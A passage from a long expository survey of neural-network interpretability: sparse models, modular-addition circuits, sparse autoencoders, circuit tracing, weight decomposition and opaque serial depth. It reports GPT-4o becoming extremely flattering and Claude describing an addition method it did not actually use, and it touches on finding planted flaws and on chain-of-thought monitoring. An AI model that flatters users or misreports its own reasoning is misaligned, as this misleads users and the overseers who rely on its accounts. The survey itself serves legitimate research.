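| Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuous values | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Parameters without assigned meanings | No | No |
| Training that depends on the order of the examples | No | Yes |

Nobody could follow a decision tree with millions of nested conditions. But even in a very large naive Bayes classifier, a person could work out where any one number came from, because it might be how often the word "good" appears in positive reviews. A network with two weights is easy to run by hand, but its weights are hard to trace because each may depend on thousands of examples and the order in which they arrived.

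Nonlinearity alone doesn't make a model hard to read, because some nonlinear rules are simple. One of Søgaard's trees outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. No linear rule based on colour and shape could do this, but the tree is easy to follow. Søgaard argues that a model can also be readable when its parameters have no assigned meanings, and compares a network's hidden units to mass, which is volume times density and can serve as shorthand in a longer calculation. A tree that used mass would still be readable. When a combination of inputs is too complicated to grasp, Søgaard attributes the difficulty to size. Søgaard therefore hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque, and calls this hypothesis bold.

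This conflicts with Boge, who treats the lack of assigned meanings as central. Søgaard also points out that several other learning algorithms can be large, depend on order and have many parameters without assigned meanings, which makes it doubtful that deep learning is special.

A small model with unexplained inputs might be a counterexample to Søgaard's hypothesis. Suppose the threshold unit that computes AND gets its inputs from two unlabelled columns of a file. Without knowing whether the columns record symptoms, votes or light switches, nobody can say what the unit detects. The unit is transparent by the letter of Søgaard's definition, because a person can explain each output in terms of the inputs, but what it learned about the world is still unknown. Søgaard's examples don't test this case, because colour, shape, volume and density already have names.

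When a model's inputs come from an unlabelled file, the missing labels are a gap in our knowledge of the data, not of the model. But the 4,096 features that feed a reward model's final layer are computed by the model itself, so not knowing what they measure is a gap in our knowledge of the model. The size of the layers below may well be why nobody can trace those features. Even if we could trace them, we would not necessarily have a concept for what they measure, so Boge's problem would remain.

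Size alone is also probably not enough to make learned content hard to read. In a telephone directory with a billion entries, a single entry still explains each answer. Søgaard's large models are hard to follow because so many parameters can affect one answer, as when hundreds of positive words in a review outweigh hundreds of negative ones. The number of parameters that affect a given answer is therefore a better candidate for the cause than the total number. Adding one property at a time can also miss causes that work together. Nonlinearity doesn't make a small tree hard to read, but in a large network it stops people from considering each weight separately, as they can in naive Bayes.

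Søgaard thinks that a complete training history would let researchers find out how the data produced the model. Stein and Raidl hold that even full access is not enough, because training behaves like a complex system in nature. In one experiment they cite, changing a single parameter of the distribution of starting weights determined whether training converged. In another, an invisible change to one training image reversed the trained model's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. Each weight's update also depends on the current values of the other weights and affects their later updates. Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, since a network without these properties would learn in a fundamentally different way.

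Even if that is right, the finished network could still be readable. Søgaard notes that randomly drawn starting weights could, with tiny probability, be identical to the trained network's weights. The two networks would be equally easy or hard to read, although one was never trained.

### Is the subject matter to blame?

Critics of deep learning on the forum LessWrong often complain of "giant inscrutable matrices" and would prefer AI systems made of something easier to read. One post there replied that the difficulty comes mainly from what the models learn about, and that any model able to predict all human text as well as GPT-4 would also be very hard to read at first. People write about things that exist, might exist or could not exist, so a model that predicts their writing has to represent an enormous range of subjects. Lillicrap and Kording's argument that much of the world has no compact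 description supports the same conclusion.

The post also argued that general intelligence probably requires a large number of simple connected units, since neither evolution nor engineering has produced it any other way. Among such systems, artificial networks may be the easiest to read. In a brain, neurons fire at different times, and even the strength of a synapse is hard to measure. A computer stores an artificial network's weights in a file and multiplies the matrices in a fixed order.

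One reader answered with a thought experiment in which a huge team of skilled programmers writes a chatbot by hand. To play chess, it runs a chess engine, and to write a poem, it uses code that checks rhymes and counts syllables. It also has a long list of facts, including that penguins live in Antarctica. If someone changes "Antarctica" to "Canada" in that entry, penguins start to appear in the chatbot's poems about Canada and disappear from those about Antarctica. The program would contain as much knowledge as a language model, but anyone could find and change a given piece of it.

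Nobody has built this program, so the thought experiment shows what readable knowledge would look like, not that it is achievable. Another reader offered chess as a real case. Programmers once wrote rules by hand for judging positions, and these worked reasonably well until neural networks replaced them. In this reader's view, hand-built representations were replaced because they took longer to develop, and they would have kept improving with more work.

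Other readers argued that interpretability research already assumes a readable version exists, because it aims to recover a network's algorithm in a form people can understand. The post's author replied that a readable version may exist but be impossible to find without going through a neural network. For example, many networks have an exactly equivalent decision tree, but finding it with methods designed for trees might take longer than the lifetime of the sun. This is a good reply to people who want to abandon neural networks, but it does not show that the network's own form is as readable as the subject allows.

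The post compared present-day researchers to an astronomer in 1600 who despaired of the tables of planetary observations in which Kepler later found simple laws. But a reader pointed out that those tables recorded something people could not change, whereas engineers choose how to build a network. Another reader agreed that there was probably no easy alternative but objected that networks are also full of confused representations that make them harder to read than they need to be. The author conceded that the post had covered these difficulties too briefly.

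The subject matter probably sets a minimum length for a complete description of what a language model knows, but individual pieces need not be hard to find. An encyclopaedia is too long to memorise, but a reader can look up penguins in a few seconds.

### More features than neurons

Networks have no such index, partly because of superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons but needs to represent three features, A, B and C. It can give them three directions, 120 degrees apart:

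| Active feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later unit can detect A by multiplying the two values by A's direction, (1, 0), adding the products and replacing a negative result with 0. It outputs 1 when A is active and 0 when B or C is. The same method works for B and C, so three features fit into two neurons if only one is active at a time. If A and B are both active, the neurons hold 0.5 and 0.87, and the later units for A and B each output 0.5 instead of 1.

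Someone who sees only that neuron 1 is at −0.5 cannot tell whether B or C is active. With three neurons, each feature could have its own. The subject matter is the same in both cases, so the difficulty here comes entirely from the design.

Superposition may be less of an obstacle than researchers thought. The usual tool for undoing it is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary neurons in language models form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce. This makes it more practical to trace a computation through the neurons themselves, though some neurons could still have several meanings.

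The parts of an architecture, such as layers and attention heads, don't necessarily match the jobs that the network does. One job may involve several heads in different layers, and a single neuron may help with several jobs. The standard training loss does not reward the network for keeping these jobs separate.

### Networks with most of their weights at zero

If design makes networks harder to read, a different design should make them easier to read. OpenAI tested this by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero, hoping that a network with only a few connections per neuron would be less tangled and easier to understand (*Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, 2025).

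In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark.

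For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could perform it alone. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activity and required the circuit to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86 per cent. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

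The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the string. Removing the circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact sharply reduced performance on the task.

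They also found how one model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far, so the average falls as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is strong evidence that the researchers had understood the mechanism, because they used it to predict errors in the complete model, not just in the extracted circuit.

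Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. A member of the team later called this range pessimistic because they had made little effort to be efficient. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls this a "terrible cost" of being sure that no connections exist merely as interference between features. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also served other functions.

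The circuits they explained by hand were among the simplest, and each took a researcher about a day. In a comment on leogao's forum post of the same name (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale, since the circuitry for a model's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons.

### Are the sparse models really easier to read?

A small circuit is useful only if it describes what the full model does. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work on simple English stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the extraction method could also find circuits for tasks the model had never learned. In one nonsense task, the correct next word was "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. A circuit of about 30 nodes got over 95 per cent of these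 right, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he".

Another task used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two people in the extraction data always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the pronoun right either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both people had the same gender, the full model still chose correctly 81 per cent of the time, so it must usually have used the first name. Many of the extracted circuits relied on the second name and failed.

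Drori blames the extraction method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. Drori also set the removed parts to zero instead of to their averages, which may have made the circuits less faithful. Still, the 16-fold figure depends on a similar extraction method, so it is weaker evidence than the successful prediction about brackets. Other tools can mislead in the same way. According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a popular method for tracing circuits can represent a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations that gives the same answers.

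Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without extracting circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. They then used a language model to generate rules for when the weight mattered, such as near words like "called" and "shouted". A good rule had to account for at least three-quarters of the weight's effect while applying to no more than half of the text. They tested the best rule first on the text used to generate it, then on ten new samples.

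| Model | Weights with a good rule on the original text | Weights whose rule held up reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The figures are for nonzero weights. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity raised the share of weights with a reliable rule about sixfold, though roughly nine in ten still had none. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. Most of the apparent successes in the first column for dense models disappeared on new text, so without that check those models would have seemed much more readable than they were.

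### Giving functions their own parts

Another design would keep a network's functions in separate parts. One reader of the LessWrong post argued that an AI system is easier to interpret if one component models the world and another, the value function, estimates how well a situation will turn out. Each component might be inscrutable, but someone who wanted to know what the system valued would at least know where to look. Other readers suggested adding deliberate bottlenecks between parts, or a scratchpad that the system has to use for reasoning. The post's author supported such efforts but suspected there are limits to how modular an intelligent system can be.

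The CoinRun agents already had a value function, the critic, so the researchers knew where to look, but they still had to run tests to find out what the critic had learned to value. CRATE's matrices also have stated roles, but training determines what they contain.

A part may also do more than the job a diagram assigns it. The named units in concept bottleneck models can carry extra information, and a world model could likewise come to encode other things, such as what the system prefers. Designers would have to test for this or restrict what can pass between the parts. Even so, searching one component instead of the whole network is a real gain when the network has billions of weights.

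### How to tell the explanations apart

Most of these explanations are compatible. A rich subject requires a large model, a large model can use many weights for each answer, and superposition mixes up what those weights do. People might also lack a concept for some of what the model has learned. The disagreements are about how much a better design can help and whether a small model is always readable.

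Researchers can separate the effects of design and subject matter by training different designs on the same data until they perform equally well. If subject matter alone made models hard to read, the designs should be about equally hard to read. OpenAI's comparison of sparse and dense models counts against that explanation, as does the evidence from individual weights, but only for small models and simple behaviour. If subject matter becomes the main obstacle in more capable models, the advantage of sparse models should shrink as they improve, until their circuits are also too complicated to follow. Gao and colleagues would like to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, which would allow a much better test. They acknowledge that capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

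Søgaard's hypothesis needs a different test, because making a large model easier to trace would not show whether tracing is enough. A better test would use a network with a few dozen weights that reliably predicts something scientists cannot explain, since they could follow every step of its arithmetic by hand. If Søgaard is right, they could then say why it makes its predictions, but if Boge is right, they might still not know what it had discovered.

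## How far can learned content be read from the weights?

Researchers have traced nearly all of the computation in one small trained network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got those pairs right, but it did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data. Its accuracy on them then rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed improvement called grokking. The researchers then looked in the weights for the method it had learned.

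They found that the network turns addition into rotation. It places each number a on a circle at an angle of wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then works in three steps:

1. It represents the inputs a and b by the cosines and sines of wa and wb.
2. It combines these to get the cosine and sine of w(a + b). For example, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
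3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

Adding 113 to a number rotates it by a whole number of circles, so the remainder comes out automatically. But one frequency isn't enough. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, which scores 1. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If the network adds the two scores, the wrong answer gets 0.008 and the right one gets 2. The trained network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

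Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's computation. When they kept only the output terms at the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the terms they removed had been slightly harmful noise. When they instead removed the ten directions (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) through which the neurons affect the answer, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

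The account also explained the grokking. The circuit for rotation formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the loss on new pairs stayed flat. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay (a training pressure that shrinks the weights) removed the network's memorised answers. But Nanda and colleagues could not have predicted when the improvement would come.

### The clock and the pizza

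Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and reported a second procedure. They called the one that Nanda and colleagues had found the clock, because adding hours on a clock face works the same way. In the new one, the pizza, the network averages the two points on the circle. The average lies inside the circle, and its direction indicates the answer, as if the network were working out which slice of a pizza it had landed on. The two procedures score an answer c as follows:

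clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza is the distance of the average from the centre. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, the scores for the correct answer would be:

| Sum | Correct answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The factor is the same for every c, so both procedures usually rank the answers in the same order. The pizza procedure fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. With 12 numbers, the average of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, so the average doesn't determine whether the answer is 8 or 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, and the networks also combine several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums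 right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent. A clock network with three circles got them all right.

The architecture affects which procedure appears. The clock has to multiply values from one input by values from the other, which attention can do. The pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can compute easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from 0, where the network weights all tokens equally, to 1, where attention works normally. Networks tended to learn the pizza when attention was weak and the clock when it was strong, and wider networks needed stronger attention for the clock to become more common. But only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks and under 12 per cent of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain the rest.

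Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that there are two algorithms. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons by frequency and studied each group as a whole. In both networks, the inputs to each group formed the same flat disc, the shape expected from the pizza algorithm. They found nearly the same pattern in hundreds of newly trained networks of both designs. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

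*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already questioned part of the original account. It describes all these networks as approximating the Chinese remainder theorem, a method of identifying a number from its remainders. It also found that the first layer of neurons receives a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, whereas Nanda and colleagues had modelled the neurons with products of the two.

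The evidence for the shared disc is strong, but the networks still differ in important ways. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between a and b, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Whether these are two algorithms or two versions of one depends partly on how detailed the description is. Both sides agree that the networks represent numbers as angles at a few frequencies, but disagree about the middle step.

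Reading a network therefore requires identifying its internal variables and what they stand for, such as the angle of a number at frequency 14. It also requires stating the computation that connects these variables and predicting what will happen when someone changes or removes them. Nanda and colleagues did all of this for a network with 113 possible inputs in each position, and it took a great deal of manual work.

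### A dictionary for activations

For a language model, nobody has a short list of likely variables to start from. Amodei recounts that Anthropic began looking for them in 2021 and found some neurons with clear meanings, but most were an incoherent mixture of words and concepts because of superposition. The team, in parallel with others, then turned to dictionary learning, an existing technique from signal processing. It usually works like this:

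1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations x of one layer.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder to turn x into a long list of feature values a and then back into x.
3. They label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, often with another language model doing the labelling.
4. They raise or lower a feature in the original model to see whether its behaviour changes as the label suggests.

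A typical loss for the autoencoder is:

‖x − Da‖² + λΣaᵢ

The columns of D are the features' directions. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the second keeps most features at zero. In the earlier example of three features stored in two neurons, the sparsest exact description of the readings 0.5 and 0.87 is A = 1 and B = 1.

Amodei reports that the features were much subtler than expected from single neurons. One responded to literal or figurative hedging, and another to genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3 per cent of them.

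That percentage is hard to interpret, because the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during". A single feature for saying "during" should have been active on all 12, but no feature was. Larger dictionaries tended to split such concepts further. A specific feature can also take over part of a general one, leaving, for example, a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. A list of features therefore contains whatever helped a dictionary of a certain size reconstruct the activations, and the model may divide up concepts differently.

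### Tracing one answer

A list of features also doesn't explain how the model uses them. Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, developed circuit tracing to find the steps between a prompt and the next token:

1. They train a replacement for the model's neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features take their input at one layer and help to reproduce the neurons' output at that layer and all later ones.
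2. For a particular prompt, they copy the attention patterns from the original model and add correction terms for whatever the replacement gets wrong. The outputs then match exactly.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection.
4. They discard the features that matter least. This typically removes nine-tenths of them and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour.
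5. They label the rest and group similar ones by hand.
6. They change these groups in the original model and compare the effects with the ones they expected.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". There was also a direct route from Dallas to Austin, but the trace showed that the model did not rely only on an answer memorised from a similar sentence. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

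Lindsey and colleagues also compared a traced computation with the model's own account of it. Given 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used two main routes at once. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other worked out the last digit from a memorised fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in that conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of the method the model described. They suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

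These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their traces gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful traces captured only a small part of the mechanism. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

Some of the failures occur because the method copies the model's attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B. The trace attributed this answer to features that respond to text following "(b)", but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right. The important step was choosing where to attend, which the method takes as given.

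Other failures come from the correction terms, which nobody can interpret. One prompt asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost everything active on the scrambled words was a correction term, so the researchers could not trace what caused the refusal. This is a problem for safety work because people most want an explanation when a prompt is unusual.

### Splitting the weights

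Dictionary learning and circuit tracing both describe a model's activations using a second network, which may not work the way the model does. Since 2025, other researchers, many of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, have tried to divide up the model's own weights instead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first of these methods. It searches for components that add up to the model's weights, where each is as simple as possible and only a few are needed for any one input.

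A matrix with four weights shows the idea:

W = [2, 1; 1, 2] = [1.5, 1.5; 1.5, 1.5] + [0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5]

(The semicolons separate the rows.) Suppose the network's two input values are always equal or opposite. For the input (1, 1), the first component gives (3, 3) and the second gives (0, 0). For (1, −1), the first gives (0, 0) and the second gives (1, −1). Each input therefore needs only one component, although both inputs use all four of the original weights. If the inputs were always (1, 0) or (0, 1), splitting the matrix into its columns would be better. The right way to divide the weights depends on the data the network processes as well as on the weights.

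The original method needed too much computation for larger networks and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needed less computation and was better at recovering the mechanisms of toy networks where the right answer was already known. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, May 2026) extended the approach to a small language model. Its method is called adversarial because it tests a decomposition against the removals most likely to break it. If a component is supposed to be irrelevant to an input, removing it should do no harm, even in the worst combination with other removals.

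Goodfire describes the result as a set of subcomponents that each carry out a small part of the learned algorithm, and says that a small fraction of them accounts for the network's behaviour on any input. In a forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers emphasise that the method can decompose attention layers, which has been difficult with transcoders and sparse autoencoders. They also used the subcomponents to trace the model's computation on some prompts.

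The post's claim that the approach is "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about seems optimistic. In the October 2026 version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers expect that larger models will require further improvements and reveal unforeseen problems. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, say that decomposing a large model is risky because it takes so much computing power. They propose recovering only the components that process chosen inputs and leaving the rest in one large remainder. They used this method to extract the part of a small transformer that handles CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The method takes less computing power than a full decomposition, but someone has to choose the inputs, so it is less useful for finding behaviour that nobody suspects.

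### What researchers had read by late 2026

The most detailed published traces of a commercial model are still case studies of particular prompts. The best-known are of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024. The largest replacement model built for it had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token, and reproduced the neurons' output with an error of 21.7 per cent. The remaining 78.3 per cent doesn't measure how much researchers understand, because many features have vague labels and the figure does not cover attention.

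Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 presents preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will change the model's behaviour. *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 introduces a sparse autoencoder that averages over whole turns of a conversation. Anthropic asks readers to treat both as they would a colleague's comments at a lab meeting.

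*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) makes a more general claim. It reports that Claude has a small set of representations that it can describe, control and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing underneath. If so, the addition example is part of a broader pattern, and asking a model how it reached an answer could reveal something about the small set but would miss most of the computation.

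In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues listed several open problems: explaining attention, finding features at the right level of generality, accounting for features that matter because something has suppressed them, and making sure that a replacement model works by the same mechanism as the original. Progress on these has been uneven. Weight decomposition addresses attention and the mismatch in mechanism, but so far only in small models. Analysis also still takes a lot of human time, because a complete trace is too large to read and people have to group and label what is left after pruning.

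In 2025, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also bet strongly that within five to ten years, interpretability would provide an "MRI for AI" that could find a wide range of faults even in very advanced models. The method behind the published traces gives insight into only a quarter of chosen prompts, so it is far from meeting the 2027 goal. But detecting a fault may not require a full reading of the model. Amodei mentions an exercise in which some teams productively used interpretability tools to find a flaw that others had planted in a model.

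Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives a counterexample from a real product. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody detected the problem beforehand from a circuit or feature. Potts, who works in the field and is optimistic about it, wrote in August 2025 that interpretability still had no success story in safety.

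Some doubt that anyone can ever meaningfully interpret the best models. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things. This is a good reason to keep trying, but the study of the 6502 chip showed that full access to a system is not enough to understand it.

### Could someone find a plausible story for anything?

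A researcher who can choose from millions of features, and decide how to label and group them, could probably construct a sensible-looking explanation for almost any output. This is a serious worry because Drori's extraction method found compact circuits in smaller, sparse models even for nonsense tasks that the models had never learned.

A good fit is weak evidence that a formula describes the algorithm a network uses. After isolating a single circle in a pizza network, Zhong and colleagues compared the network's outputs with both of their formulas. The pizza formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, but the clock formula, which was wrong for this network, still explained 75.4 per cent. Anyone who had tried only the clock formula might have thought it was reasonable and put the rest down to noise. Comparing the two formulas was much more informative than either figure alone.

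Examples that activate a feature can mislead too. Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, based on ordinary text. When they checked it on all 10,000 additions of numbers below 100, it responded to pairs ending in 6 and 9, so it was part of the calculation rather than the result. They caught the error because they could test every case, which isn't possible for a concept such as refusal.

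Changing the model is a better test, though its strength depends on how it is done. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust their interpretation to fit the results. But they usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect. Some agreement is also guaranteed, because the technique holds the activations in the chosen layers at their altered values, and any effect on features within those layers therefore has to match the trace. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues relied most on changes in the model's final output.

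An intervention is most convincing when it produces a specific new answer that the researchers predicted. Damaging almost any part of a model can stop it from outputting "Austin", but few changes would make it output "Sacramento". The addition feature passed a similar test in an unexpected setting. It was also active when the model had to predict the year, 1995, in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. That result would be unlikely if their interpretation of the feature had been invented to fit a few sums.

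Researchers can also check a trace by testing whether an intervention works only at the location the trace identifies. Asked for a rhyming couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku ended the second line with "rabbit", and features for that word were active before the line began. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features and activated a feature for "green" instead, repeating the intervention at one token after another. The intervention affected the final word only at the line break, where the trace had placed the planning. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the result does not show that the model always plans its rhymes.

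Predictions can also fail, and the failures help show which parts of an account are wrong. In the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the feature for the 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for the 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn readers not to take the first result too literally. The failed prediction rules out this exact account of what happens without one of the digits, but not the broader claim that the model handles size and last digit separately.

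More systematic checks gave mixed results. Across many pairs of features, the influence a trace assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second of removing the first. Making the same change in the replacement model and the original produced effects that pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew with each further layer. A trace is therefore more trustworthy about neighbouring steps than about a long chain of them.

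Tests that try to break an explanation provide stronger evidence than tests that look for confirmation. The clearest example is the worst-case removals in weight decomposition, whose developers write on LessWrong that their results cast some doubt on most other methods of finding subnetworks. Researchers can also apply a method to a meaningless task, as Drori did, or to a network with a known mechanism, as Bushnaq and colleagues did. If a method finds a neat circuit for the meaningless task or misses the known mechanism, researchers should not trust it on a large model without further evidence.

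None of these tests shows what an explanation has left out. To find out, researchers have to remove everything the explanation does not cover and check whether the network still works. When Nanda and colleagues did this for addition, the network improved. The nearest equivalent for circuit tracing is to run the replacement model without its correction terms. Ameisen and colleagues did this for an 18-layer model, much smaller than a commercial one. Their best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts, even though it still used the original attention layers.

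## Which alignment arguments need which kind of knowledge?

People who argue about AI safety often make claims about "neural networks" without saying which ones. They might mean every network with a certain architecture, whatever its weights, or the networks a training recipe tends to produce, or one trained model. Each kind of claim needs different evidence, as the threshold unit illustrates.

| Claim | What it covers | What someone has to know |
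|---|---|---|
| No unit of this form computes "one or the other but not both" | Every setting of the weights | The formula |
| Training on the four OR examples produces a unit that computes OR | The settings that training reaches | The learning rule, the examples and the starting weights |
| The unit on the table computes AND | One setting of the weights | Its three weights, or its output for all four inputs |

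We can establish the last claim from behaviour alone because we can test all four of the unit's possible inputs, but nobody can test a language model on every possible prompt.

A claim that holds for every setting of a model's weights is the most convenient kind, since it applies before anyone has trained the model. But such claims rarely settle questions about goals, because an architecture that can run an honest chatbot can almost certainly run a deceptive one with different weights.

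### How long a transformer can reason without writing

One useful safety claim holds for every setting of a transformer's weights. If a task takes enough steps that each depend on the last, some of the intermediate results have to pass through text the model writes, such as the intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, that many models write before they answer. This is because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and at each layer attention can draw on earlier tokens only through values from lower layers. To get a result from the top layer back to the bottom, the model has to write a token and read it in again.

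In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turned this argument into a measurement. They treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that does not pass through anything a person could interpret. They count ordinary tokens as interpretable. Adding 1,024 numbers, for example, has a depth of 10, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on. For the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, one of Google's open-weight models, they calculated that the depth is at most 11,662. They also wrote a program that estimates a network's depth from its architecture alone.

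A shallow circuit can sometimes do a task that seems to take many steps. Suppose each page of a book names another page, and the task is to find where 1,024 jumps lead. A person would make the jumps one at a time. A computer with enough processors could work out, for every page at once, where two jumps lead, then four, then eight, and finish in ten rounds. The definition therefore uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. It also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a huge lookup table could replace any calculation.

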